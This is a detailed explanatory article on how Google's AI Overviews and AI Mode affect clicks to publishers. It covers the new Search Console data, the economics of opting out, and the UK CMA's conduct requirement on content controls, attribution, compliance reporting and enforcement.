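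Click-through rates in the new report are hard to compare with those for ordinary results. According to Search Engine Journal, a link in an AI Overview counts as an impression only when someone scrolls or expands it into view, and a follow-up question in AI Mode counts as a new query that can generate further impressions. An ordinary result counts as soon as the page containing it loads, even if nobody scrolls that far. Totals can also differ within the report. The chart counts two links to one site in an AI feature as a single impression, while the table of pages counts by page, according to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*.

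### The first click figures

The one statistic Google published with the new data is that 50% of sites appearing in its AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. The other half presumably have an equal or lower rate in AI features.

People who checked their own sites that week got conflicting results. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) found that ten sites' combined click-through rate in AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half their rate in web search. Wilson-Beales also found lower rates in the AI features on most of the sites he checked. But *Search Console AI Clicks* (Sanchez, 2026) found higher rates on most sites belonging to clients of BlakSheep Creative, a marketing agency for small businesses.

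These results can all be true because Google's statistic counts every site equally, whereas a combined rate depends mostly on the largest sites. For example, nine small sites might each get 30 clicks from 1,000 AI impressions, a rate of 3%, while one large site gets 5,000 clicks from a million, a rate of 0.5%. If all ten have a rate of 2% in ordinary search, nine of them do better in the AI features, but the combined AI rate is only about 0.5%.

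The type of site probably matters too. An AI answer that recommends three plumbers may well lead to a click, because the searcher still has to contact one, while someone who asks why a minister resigned may be satisfied with two sentences. None of these checks used a representative sample, but publishers have good reason to doubt that Google's 50% applies to them.

Wilson-Beales found that a typical site got a noticeable minority of its search clicks from AI features. Between the two periods he compared, AI impressions rose on every site, but click-through rates fell on most of them. The gap between visibility and clicks was wider in Discover, where AI features accounted for a large part of most publishers' visibility but a much smaller part of their clicks. One site got almost no visits from these features. People may have read the summary and moved on, or Google may have written summaries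 mainly for stories that few would have opened anyway.

He also notes that Google hasn't said whether the report includes clicks on Top Stories links inside AI Overviews. If it does, a newspaper's AI click-through rate may partly reflect clicks on its headlines in the news carousel, and the site's owner could mistake these for clicks on citations.

For an owner considering opting out, the most useful number in the report is the total of AI clicks, which is roughly the most traffic the site could lose directly. Wilson-Beales calls this the traffic "exposed" by an opt-out, since some of those readers would arrive through ordinary results instead. The report doesn't show how many people read an AI answer without visiting any site, and a publisher would most like to win back these readers.

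### How AI answers affect clicks

The best-known figures come from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, which tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of Google searches that produced an AI summary and in 15% of those that didn't. When a summary appeared, they clicked a link inside it in only 1% of searches. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one, according to the website techhelp.ca.

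Pew recorded what people did but didn't control who saw a summary. Google tends to show summaries for questions it can answer in a paragraph, and people who want a quick fact may not click much anyway. So some of the gap between 8% and 15% would probably exist without AI summaries.

Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (February 2026) addresses part of this problem by comparing the same searches before and after Google introduced the feature. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, compared desktop click-through rates in December 2023 and December 2025 for 150,000 search terms that now produce an AI Overview and 150,000 informational terms that don't. It used the second group to estimate how much rates would have changed without AI Overviews. Ahrefs concluded that an Overview cuts the top-ranked page's click-through rate by 58%, up from 34.5% in its earlier study.

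The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, and they may not have. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that click-through rates on informational searches without an AI Overview rose from 2.93% to 3.97% during 2025. Seer attributes this to the searches left without an Overview increasingly coming from people who were going to click anyway. If so, comparing against those searches would overstate the harm. Ahrefs measured only the top result on desktop, so 58% isn't an estimate of what a whole site loses.

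Publishers' own data look at least as bad. When MailOnline ranked first, its click-through rate was about 13% on desktop and 20% on mobile without an AI Overview, and below 5% on desktop and 7% on mobile with one, according to figures that Search Engine Journal reproduced. These figures have the same weakness as Pew's, because the searches with Overviews were different from those without.

The field experiment by Agarwal and Sen is stronger evidence because the researchers decided which participants saw AI Overviews. They found that the overviews substantially reduced visits to other websites. Something Inc., a consultancy, cites a causal study of 1,065 Chrome users that found a 39.8% drop in outbound clicks. This seems to be the same experiment.

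That is very close to Pew's result. If people click an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and a summary link in another 1%, the total of 9% is 40% below the 15% for searches without a summary. The match is partly luck, since the two studies measured different people a year apart and counted clicks slightly differently. But it suggests that differences in the type of search don't explain most of Pew's gap.

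The experiment's participants agreed to install a browser extension, so they may not be typical users, and the result doesn't cover AI Mode. The experiment also didn't test an opt-out, since no single publisher can make a whole Overview disappear.

Google said in August 2025 that total clicks from Search to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, and that people were searching more than ever. This is consistent with the studies. If a fifth of searches had a summary and each of those produced 40% fewer clicks, total clicks would fall by 8%, and about 9% more searches would make up the loss. The total could also stay stable while news sites lost many clicks and other sites gained them.

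Since July 2026, Google has also said that its AI features send "billions of clicks" to websites every week. Search Engine Journal noted that Google gave no baseline, denominator or method for this figure. The AI features clearly send many people to websites, but the experiment and Pew's figures concern how many more would have gone there without them.

### Why leaving alone costs visits

Pew's click rates show why a publisher might dislike AI Overviews and still stay in them. If each click is a separate visit, 100,000 searches with an AI summary would send websites about 9,000 clicks, with about 8,000 from ordinary results and 1,000 from links in the summary. The same number of searches without a summary would send them about 15,000. These rates are correlational, so the summaries' actual effect may be smaller.

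Suppose one site gets a tenth of the ordinary clicks and 200 of the 1,000 summary clicks. Assume too that its ranking stays the same when it opts out, because Google promises not to use the setting to rank pages.

| What sites do | Site's ordinary clicks | Site's summary clicks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every site stays in | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Only this site leaves | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Every site leaves and the summary disappears | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |

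If the site alone opts out, it loses a fifth of its visits, or a tenth if half of the 200 readers find its ordinary listing instead. The summary still appears, drawing on other sources, and satisfies most of the people it satisfied before.

If every site opted out, this one would gain 500 visits. Sites face a collective action problem because they would do better as a group if they all opted out, but each loses by opting out alone. Each site therefore waits for the others.

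Even an agreement to leave together would be fragile, because a site that stayed in while its rivals left would get more of the links in the summary. If it were the only source left, it could get all 1,000 summary clicks on top of its 800 ordinary ones, compared with 1,500 clicks in total if it left too. Google might not write a summary from one source, and people might click it less often, but the site would still be better off staying in if it got more than 700 of those summary clicks. An agreement between competing publishers might also raise concerns under competition law.

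Many sites have no reason to opt out. A health charity wants people to follow its advice on vaccines and may not mind whether they read it on its own site or on Google's. A seed company that publishes a guide to lawn weeds makes its money from seeds rather than from the guide. As long as enough such sites stay in, Google could still write many of the same answers even if all newspapers and magazines opted out.

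The calculation is different for a site that Google can't easily replace. If the site's departure left Google without enough material to write summaries for some searches, the site would get clicks at the higher rate of 1,500 per 100,000 on those searches and 800 per 100,000 on the rest. It would gain clicks overall if its departure removed the summary from more than about 29% of its searches, or about 17% if half of the readers it lost from summaries came back through ordinary results. A general news site is unlikely to reach either figure. A site with the only test results for a rare type of boiler might, although Google's model could still answer from what it learned in training.

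The CMA gave the same opt-out options to every publisher whose content Google shows to people in the UK. It reasoned that if only British publishers could opt out, they might lose traffic to foreign rivals that had no such choice. The rule lets those rivals opt out too, but doesn't give them a reason to.

A site that opts out also loses visibility in AI answers. Carly Steven, who heads ecommerce and commercial editorial at the Daily Mail, told a conference in October that "it does still matter that we're on the surfaces where users are", Abu-Fadel reports. A reader who sees a newspaper named in an AI answer may remember it and visit later. Neither Search Console nor any of the click studies would record that visit as an AI click. Rahul Jain, whose company Noble helps brands appear in AI answers, argued that opting out would hurt most publishers more than it helped. He has an obvious interest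 in saying so, but the numbers support his argument for a site that opts out alone.

A publisher may value control for its own sake. An investigative magazine might accept 200 fewer visits to stop Google from condensing a 6,000-word investigation into three sentences. Lost visits matter less to publishers that earn most of their money from subscriptions than to those that sell advertising by the page view.

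### Who has opted out

Neither Google nor the CMA appears to have published how many sites have opted out, and outsiders can't see a site's setting. Shepard has written about opting a site out, but no large news publisher seems to have announced opting out.

In the autumn, Chris Dicker, chief executive of Candr Media, which owns the product-testing site Trusted Reviews, said "everyone is holding off" on opting out. Publishers didn't want to switch off a large part of their activity without knowing how much traffic it brought. Dicker expected the click data to arrive just before Black Friday, a bad time for a site that earns money from shoppers to experiment with its visibility on Google. The data arrived four days after Black Friday, in the middle of the Christmas shopping season.

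Some people in the industry had urged publishers to opt out sooner. At a Press Gazette conference on 30 June, publishing executives heard that it would be a "travesty" if none of them used the opt-out, Tobitt reports. The panellists included Eugene Huang, co-founder of Prorata, which sponsored the discussion, and Josh Muncke, head of generative AI at The Economist Group. By the autumn, Muncke's team had not tested the opt-out and wanted to make "more structured, data-driven calls".

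The collective action problem may explain why no publishers are known to have opted out, but they may also be waiting for data. The next few months should make it easier to tell which explanation is right. If large publishers see that they get few AI clicks and still don't opt out, lack of data can't have been the main obstacle.

A publisher can now measure how opting out affects its traffic by excluding some folders and keeping similar ones included, the same design that would detect a ranking penalty. The publisher should compare all visits from Google to each group of folders, because AI clicks to the excluded folders will fall to zero whatever happens to other Google traffic. It can run this test on folders today and should be able to run it on single pages from March 2027. The result would show the effect of opting out while other publishers stay in, but not what would happen if every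 publisher opted out.

### Bargaining and licensing deals

The right to opt out can benefit publishers that never use it, if it makes Google treat them better. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said on the day of the decision that publishers needed "appropriate bargaining power over how their content is used". Cross-Kovoor (2026), in *UK Publishers Gain Opt-Out From Google's AI Features Following CMA Intervention*, expected publishers to use the right mainly to negotiate, and did not predict that many would opt out.

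The CMA reasons that if publishers can leave, Google has an incentive to make staying worthwhile, for example by sending them more visits or paying them. The CMA expects page-level controls to strengthen that incentive. Google shows some signs of trying to keep publishers in. It has made links in its AI answers more prominent, added carousels of recent articles, and promoted Preferred Sources, a feature that lets people choose publishers they want to see more often. Google says use of that feature has grown sevenfold this year.

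David Buttle of the publishers' coalition SPUR takes a less generous view, according to Abu-Fadel. He thinks Google wants to send just enough traffic to keep publishers in voluntarily, so that it doesn't have to offer them anything else. Buttle and the CMA may be describing the same behaviour, since more links benefit publishers and are much cheaper for Google than licence fees.

The weakness in the CMA's argument is that a publisher's leverage depends on how much Google would lose if the publisher opted out. Google would lose very little from a site it can easily replace. In June, Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use* described the result as "a theoretical right".

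Several respondents therefore wanted the CMA to regulate payment directly. DMG Media and the consumer group Which? asked it to speed up its work on fair terms between Google and publishers. The CMA still thinks the opt-out will help correct the imbalance, but it acknowledged the concern and said it would monitor whether publishers could get fair payment. It also plans to propose more rules if publishers need them to get "a fair exchange of value".

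In *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews*, published two months before the CMA's decision, Cohen and Davies (2026) argue that an opt-out neither protects publishers' business models nor gives them a meaningful choice. Davies, a competition-law researcher at University College London, worked at Google as a software engineer until 2022. In their response to the CMA's consultation, they cited the EU's copyright directive, which gave publishers a right to refuse the use of their content or demand a fee for it. They said that Google's stronger bargaining position undermined that right and that the UK should adopt a mandatory licensing scheme instead.

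Mandatory licensing would avoid the collective action problem, since a publisher wouldn't have to threaten to leave to get paid. But someone would have to decide what each publisher's contribution to an AI answer was worth. The CMA has already dropped a simpler idea, requiring Google to credit every source that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, partly because those sources were technically difficult to identify.

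Agarwal and Sen draw a more cautious conclusion from their experiment. They think publishers should have more control over their content, but they say an opt-out "by itself, may not address the underlying economic problem", which is that people who get an AI answer are less likely to visit any website. This seems right, because people see the answer even if a particular publisher opts out.

Google has also reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI partnerships if they opt out of AI Overviews, according to Tobitt, who cites the New York Post. The CMA's notes permit private deals that keep publishers in AI Overviews. Such a deal could even count as a success for the CMA's approach, since Google would be paying for something it used to get for free.

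In the example above, the site would lose 200 visits if it alone opted out, so it has little bargaining power and might accept a small fee from Google to stay. The 6,000 visits that all the sites lose together don't affect the negotiation, because no single publisher can win them back. Each deal also makes other publishers easier to replace. If Google signs three national newspapers, it has a secure supply of reporting for most answers about British politics, so a fourth newspaper that threatens to leave will have less bargaining power than the first three did.

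## What UK law requires and how it is enforced

Google chose to offer the Search generative AI control worldwide, but UK law now requires it to offer one. The Publisher Conduct Requirement also gives Google duties that benefit sites that never opt out, most importantly to credit the pages its AI answers use.

### The legal basis

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA write rules, called conduct requirements, for a single firm once it has designated that firm as having strategic market status. The publisher rule was the first conduct requirement that the CMA imposed on any company. Steptoe's *The tiger awakes*, a law firm's account of the regime, lists two more for Google, on fair ranking and data portability, both dated 17 June 2026.

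A conduct requirement must be proportionate, serve at least one of three objectives in the Act, and belong to one of the types the Act lists. The CMA places the opt-out and the ban on retaliation under the type that stops a firm from requiring or encouraging people to use one of its services alongside another. On this view, Google had tied its AI features to ordinary search, so publishers couldn't choose search alone. This helps explain why the CMA gave publishers a right to leave the AI features rather than a right to payment.

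The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, objected that the rule would create two tiers of obligations, because Google would need publishers' effective consent for grounding while other AI developers would only have to comply with copyright law. Google also complained that it could face heavier restrictions than its "close AI rivals". The CMA replied that it was addressing problems caused by Google's position in search, independently of the government's work on copyright. The rule does treat Google differently, but publishers also can't block Google's crawler as easily as other companies' crawlers. A newspaper can block OpenAI's crawler and keep all its visits from Google Search, but it would lose most of those visits if it blocked Googlebot.

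### Duties and dates

Google has five main duties. It must give publishers controls over grounding and training, explain what the controls do and how its AI uses publishers' pages, supply figures on how people engage with those pages, attribute the pages properly, and not punish anyone for opting out. The duty to provide controls extends to the Gemini app and Vertex AI, but the duties on figures and attribution cover only the AI features in Search, so a magazine whose article is used in a Gemini app answer has no right under this rule to a link or a click count.

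Google may leave commercial information out of its explanations if publishing it might significantly harm its legitimate business interests. It must then tell the CMA what it left out and why. The CMA has said that the chance of a publisher opting out after reading the information doesn't count as significant harm by itself.

Most of the duties, including directory-level control, took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to provide page-level control. The Financial Times, the News Media Alliance and the News Media Association had argued that six months was too long for the main duties. They were probably right about the basic control, which Google released worldwide three months before the December deadline, but the click figures arrived only two days before it.

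The requirement runs until 10 October 2030, when Google's designation is due to end. The CMA can change or revoke the requirement sooner, and can carry it over if it designates Google again. Rights and obligations that arise before a change remain enforceable afterwards.

### Credit for sites that stay in

A site that opts out has no links in AI answers, so the attribution duty protects sites that stay in. Google must take "reasonable steps" to attribute their content clearly and accurately, and must give people a clear way to reach it. In doing so, it can consider the user's experience, the look of the page and the diversity of sources.

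Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a page for site owners that appeared in November, describes how Google chooses links. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the model writes an answer from the pages it has retrieved and then cites those that support it, a step Google calls corroboration. Google's systems select which of these links to show and how to show them, balancing relevance and quality against a clear layout and varied sources.

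A page can therefore contribute to an answer without getting a link. Suppose the model reads four gardening sites that all recommend cutting the lawn less closely to keep weeds down. The Overview includes that advice but links to only two of the sites, so the other two get no link even though they supplied the same advice.

Those two sites would have had a better argument under the "significant contribution" test, which the CMA dropped. Google had told the CMA that the test could force it to show dozens of sources, some of them irrelevant or unreliable. Under the final wording, an uncredited site would have to argue that Google hadn't taken reasonable steps, and one missing link is weak evidence of that. A pattern would be stronger evidence, such as Overviews regularly repeating a site's original test results and linking only to sites that had copied them.

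#### How visible a link has to be

The BBC, the Financial Times, Guardian Media Group and many others wanted the CMA to say more about what good attribution meant. Some respondents asked for "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard. Google answered that it already had an incentive to credit its sources, and that the proposed rule might make its answers worse and reduce clicks to publishers.

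The CMA made the wording more precise by requiring clear and accurate attribution instead of "sufficient" attribution. But it declined to prescribe a design, because people can reasonably disagree about what works best and a fixed design could hinder new ideas. This is sensible for details such as the shape of a link, where rules would soon go out of date. A basic minimum would have been easier to defend, such as requiring at least one named source to be visible without a tap.

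Google's display options include small link icons within the text and carousels that the reader has to expand. A reader who never opens the carousel may not learn which newspaper did the reporting. The CMA hasn't specified whether a link that appears only after a tap is a "clear means" of reaching the source.

#### Accuracy and complaints

A link is also of little use if the linked page doesn't support the claim. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports on a study in which one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support in the sources cited. An unsupported claim may still be true, but if it is false, readers could blame the newspaper linked beside it.

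The CMA originally wanted Google to publish measurements of how factual its answers were. It dropped this partly because Google's rivals wouldn't have to publish theirs, so readers couldn't compare them, and partly because it had seen no evidence that Google's answers were less factual than those of similar services. Google now has to explain only the steps it takes to ensure and measure accuracy, and how it deals with errors. Comparing Google with its rivals is reasonable in a decision about competition, but it is less reassuring to a publisher that Google has misquoted, because the error does the same damage whether or not other AI services make as many.

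The press regulator Impress and Guardian Media Group wanted a formal complaints process through which publishers could request corrections. The CMA thought this would be too onerous, because Google's index contains several billion websites and even a small share of them could produce a great many complaints. It pointed instead to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on AI answers, while accepting that publishers can't see the data these collect. It also said a publisher with continuing concerns could withdraw the affected content.

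Withdrawal is a poor remedy for a wrong attribution, because the publisher loses its link and the model may repeat the error from another site. Google must tell publishers how to flag inaccurate attribution, and its November page has a section on reporting problems. However, this gives publishers no right to have an error corrected by a certain date.

### What Google had in place on 3 December

As well as adding click figures, Google expanded its guidance in the fortnight before the deadline. It published the attribution page by 24 November. Schwartz reports that by 2 December it had also added a link in its AI guide to information on identifying Search visitors in a site's own analytics, though he mentions no label for visitors from AI answers.

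The CMA doesn't appear to have said publicly whether Google met the deadline, so the table below is a judgement based on public evidence.

| Duty | What Google offers | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control over grounding in AI search features, by directory | Search generative AI control | Met |
| The same control for single pages | Nothing designed for the purpose | Not yet due |
| Control over grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI | Google-Extended | Met |
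| Control over training, including fine-tuning for AI search | Google-Extended, according to the help page | Unknown |
| No getting withheld content by other routes | No public evidence either way | Unknown |
| Explanation of the controls and of how AI uses content | Guides, a help page and crawler documentation, which have differed on what Google-Extended covers | Partly met |
| Figures on engagement | Impressions, clicks and click-through rates, but apparently no label for visits from AI features | Partly met |
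| Clear and accurate attribution | Several kinds of link in AI answers | Unknown |
| Explanation of attribution and factuality | The November page | Met |
| No retaliation | A promise not to use the control in ranking | Unknown |

The first "met" rating is the most open to challenge, because a publisher with hundreds of folders could argue that a manual setting isn't efficient. But the wording doesn't require automation, and the setting works well enough for a site with a few large sections.

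Google has said what its training opt-out covers, but it is uncertain whether Google follows it. It is also uncertain whether Google meets the attribution requirement. Anyone can inspect the links in an AI answer, but the CMA must decide how many good links amount to reasonable steps.

### Which publishers and readers the law covers

Except for the ban on retaliation, the duties apply only when the reader is in the UK. A Brazilian newspaper has the same rights as a British one when Google shows an AI answer to someone in Leeds. The CMA considers it reasonable to rely on the location that a person's device reports, so the duties cover what an American tourist sees in London but not what a Londoner sees on holiday in Spain.

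The CMA chose this test partly because it is practical, since Google already monitors where its users are. The CMA also wanted the same attribution standards to apply to every publisher shown to UK readers, wherever it is based.

Google can choose whether to offer the control for readers outside the UK, unless another law applies. This matters even to British publishers. According to figures cited by the CMA, the Guardian earns 38% of its revenue overseas and the Independent earns about a quarter of its revenue in the United States. If Google restricted the control to the UK, both would again have to choose between appearing in AI Overviews and losing their snippets for many of those overseas readers.

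Google would find it harder to apply different rules by country to training than to grounding. It can leave a newspaper out of answers shown in the UK and include it in answers shown in the US, but a model trained on the newspaper's archive may serve both countries. Google-Extended already works globally, and the CMA noted that applying the rule more widely could spare Google the cost of running different models or systems for the UK. The training opt-out therefore seems less likely than the grounding opt-out to be narrowed to the UK.

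#### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened a competition investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of online content for AI. One question is whether Google used publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and without letting them refuse unless they gave up access to Search. The investigation was still open when the CMA imposed its rule in June 2026, and the CMA said it would consider developments in the case.

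Google's worldwide release of the control in August has probably weakened the complaint that publishers can't refuse, at least for the period since then. It doesn't resolve the complaints about payment or about what happened before August. An open investigation places no new duty on Google, so publishers can't rely on it to demand a particular control. The right that the EU's copyright directive gives press publishers doesn't oblige Google to provide a Search Console setting either.

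### Reports, audits and fines

Google must show that it complies. The CMA's *Notice under Section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires it to appoint a nominated officer to monitor compliance and submit reports. The CMA expected the officer's name within a month of the June notice, along with a written plan covering Google's internal policies, the technical means of enforcing them and the people who would oversee the work.

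The first report covers 3 June to 3 December 2026 and is due by 3 January 2027. The duties apply on only one day of that period, so the report will mostly describe preparation. The second is due by 3 July 2027 and should be the first to cover page-level control in use. After that, Google will report once a year, as long as the CMA is generally satisfied.

In each report, Google must explain how the controls work, how it has tested them, whether they cover any new AI features, and how far it has followed the Interpretative Notes. It must also give data on use, such as how many publishers have opted out and how many sites or pages are affected. Google has to list the concerns outsiders have raised about its compliance and what it did about them. The nominated officer must declare that they have taken reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that the report is complete and accurate.

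The CMA will decide how much of this Google has to publish. The first official count of opt-outs could appear early in 2027, but only if the CMA includes it in the public version.

#### Google's reports on itself

Google appoints the officer, writes the report and holds most of the evidence. Cloudflare, DMG Media, the Financial Times, the News Media Association and several others told the CMA that an independent audit at the start would give publishers more confidence, and that outside checks should continue afterwards. Google called a third-party audit inefficient and disproportionate. It also objected to reporting every six months and argued that its internal processes and governance should be enough.

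The CMA kept the six-monthly reports for the first year but decided against an audit at the start. It reasoned that the implementation plan and the reports would give it enough to review, and that it could appoint a "skilled person", an independent expert, if concerns arose later. It said this balanced effective oversight against the burden on Google.

This is adequate for duties that leave visible evidence. If an AI Overview still links to an excluded article, the publisher can send a screenshot to the CMA, which invites comments from publishers and their trade associations. Publishers cannot collect similar evidence about training, because nobody outside Google can observe it.

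An early audit would have been most useful for checking training, because Google doesn't have to remove content that a model has already learned. Suppose someone discovers in 2028 that a model was trained on the archive of a newspaper that had opted out. Google would have broken the rule only if it added the archive after the opt-out. An independent record of the training data on 3 December 2026 would help to show when Google added it. Without one, an expert appointed in 2028 would have to work from Google's records. The CMA could reduce this problem by ordering a narrow audit of training data now, which would cost much less than checking every duty.

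#### If the CMA finds a breach

The CMA can demand information from Google, commission an expert's report or open a formal conduct investigation, which the Act normally limits to six months. If it finds a breach, it can order Google to end the breach and repair the damage. It can also fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Muckle LLP's guide to the requirement. Because the limit is based on worldwide turnover, a fine could far exceed what Google earns from showing AI answers in the UK.

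A missing label in the analytics data is unlikely to lead to a fine of that size. The CMA has said it wants to work with Google on implementing the rule, so it seems more likely to start by asking Google to fix the problem. Secretly training on withheld pages would be much more serious. The Act also lets people who suffer loss from a breach sue, although a publisher would have to show what the breach had cost it.
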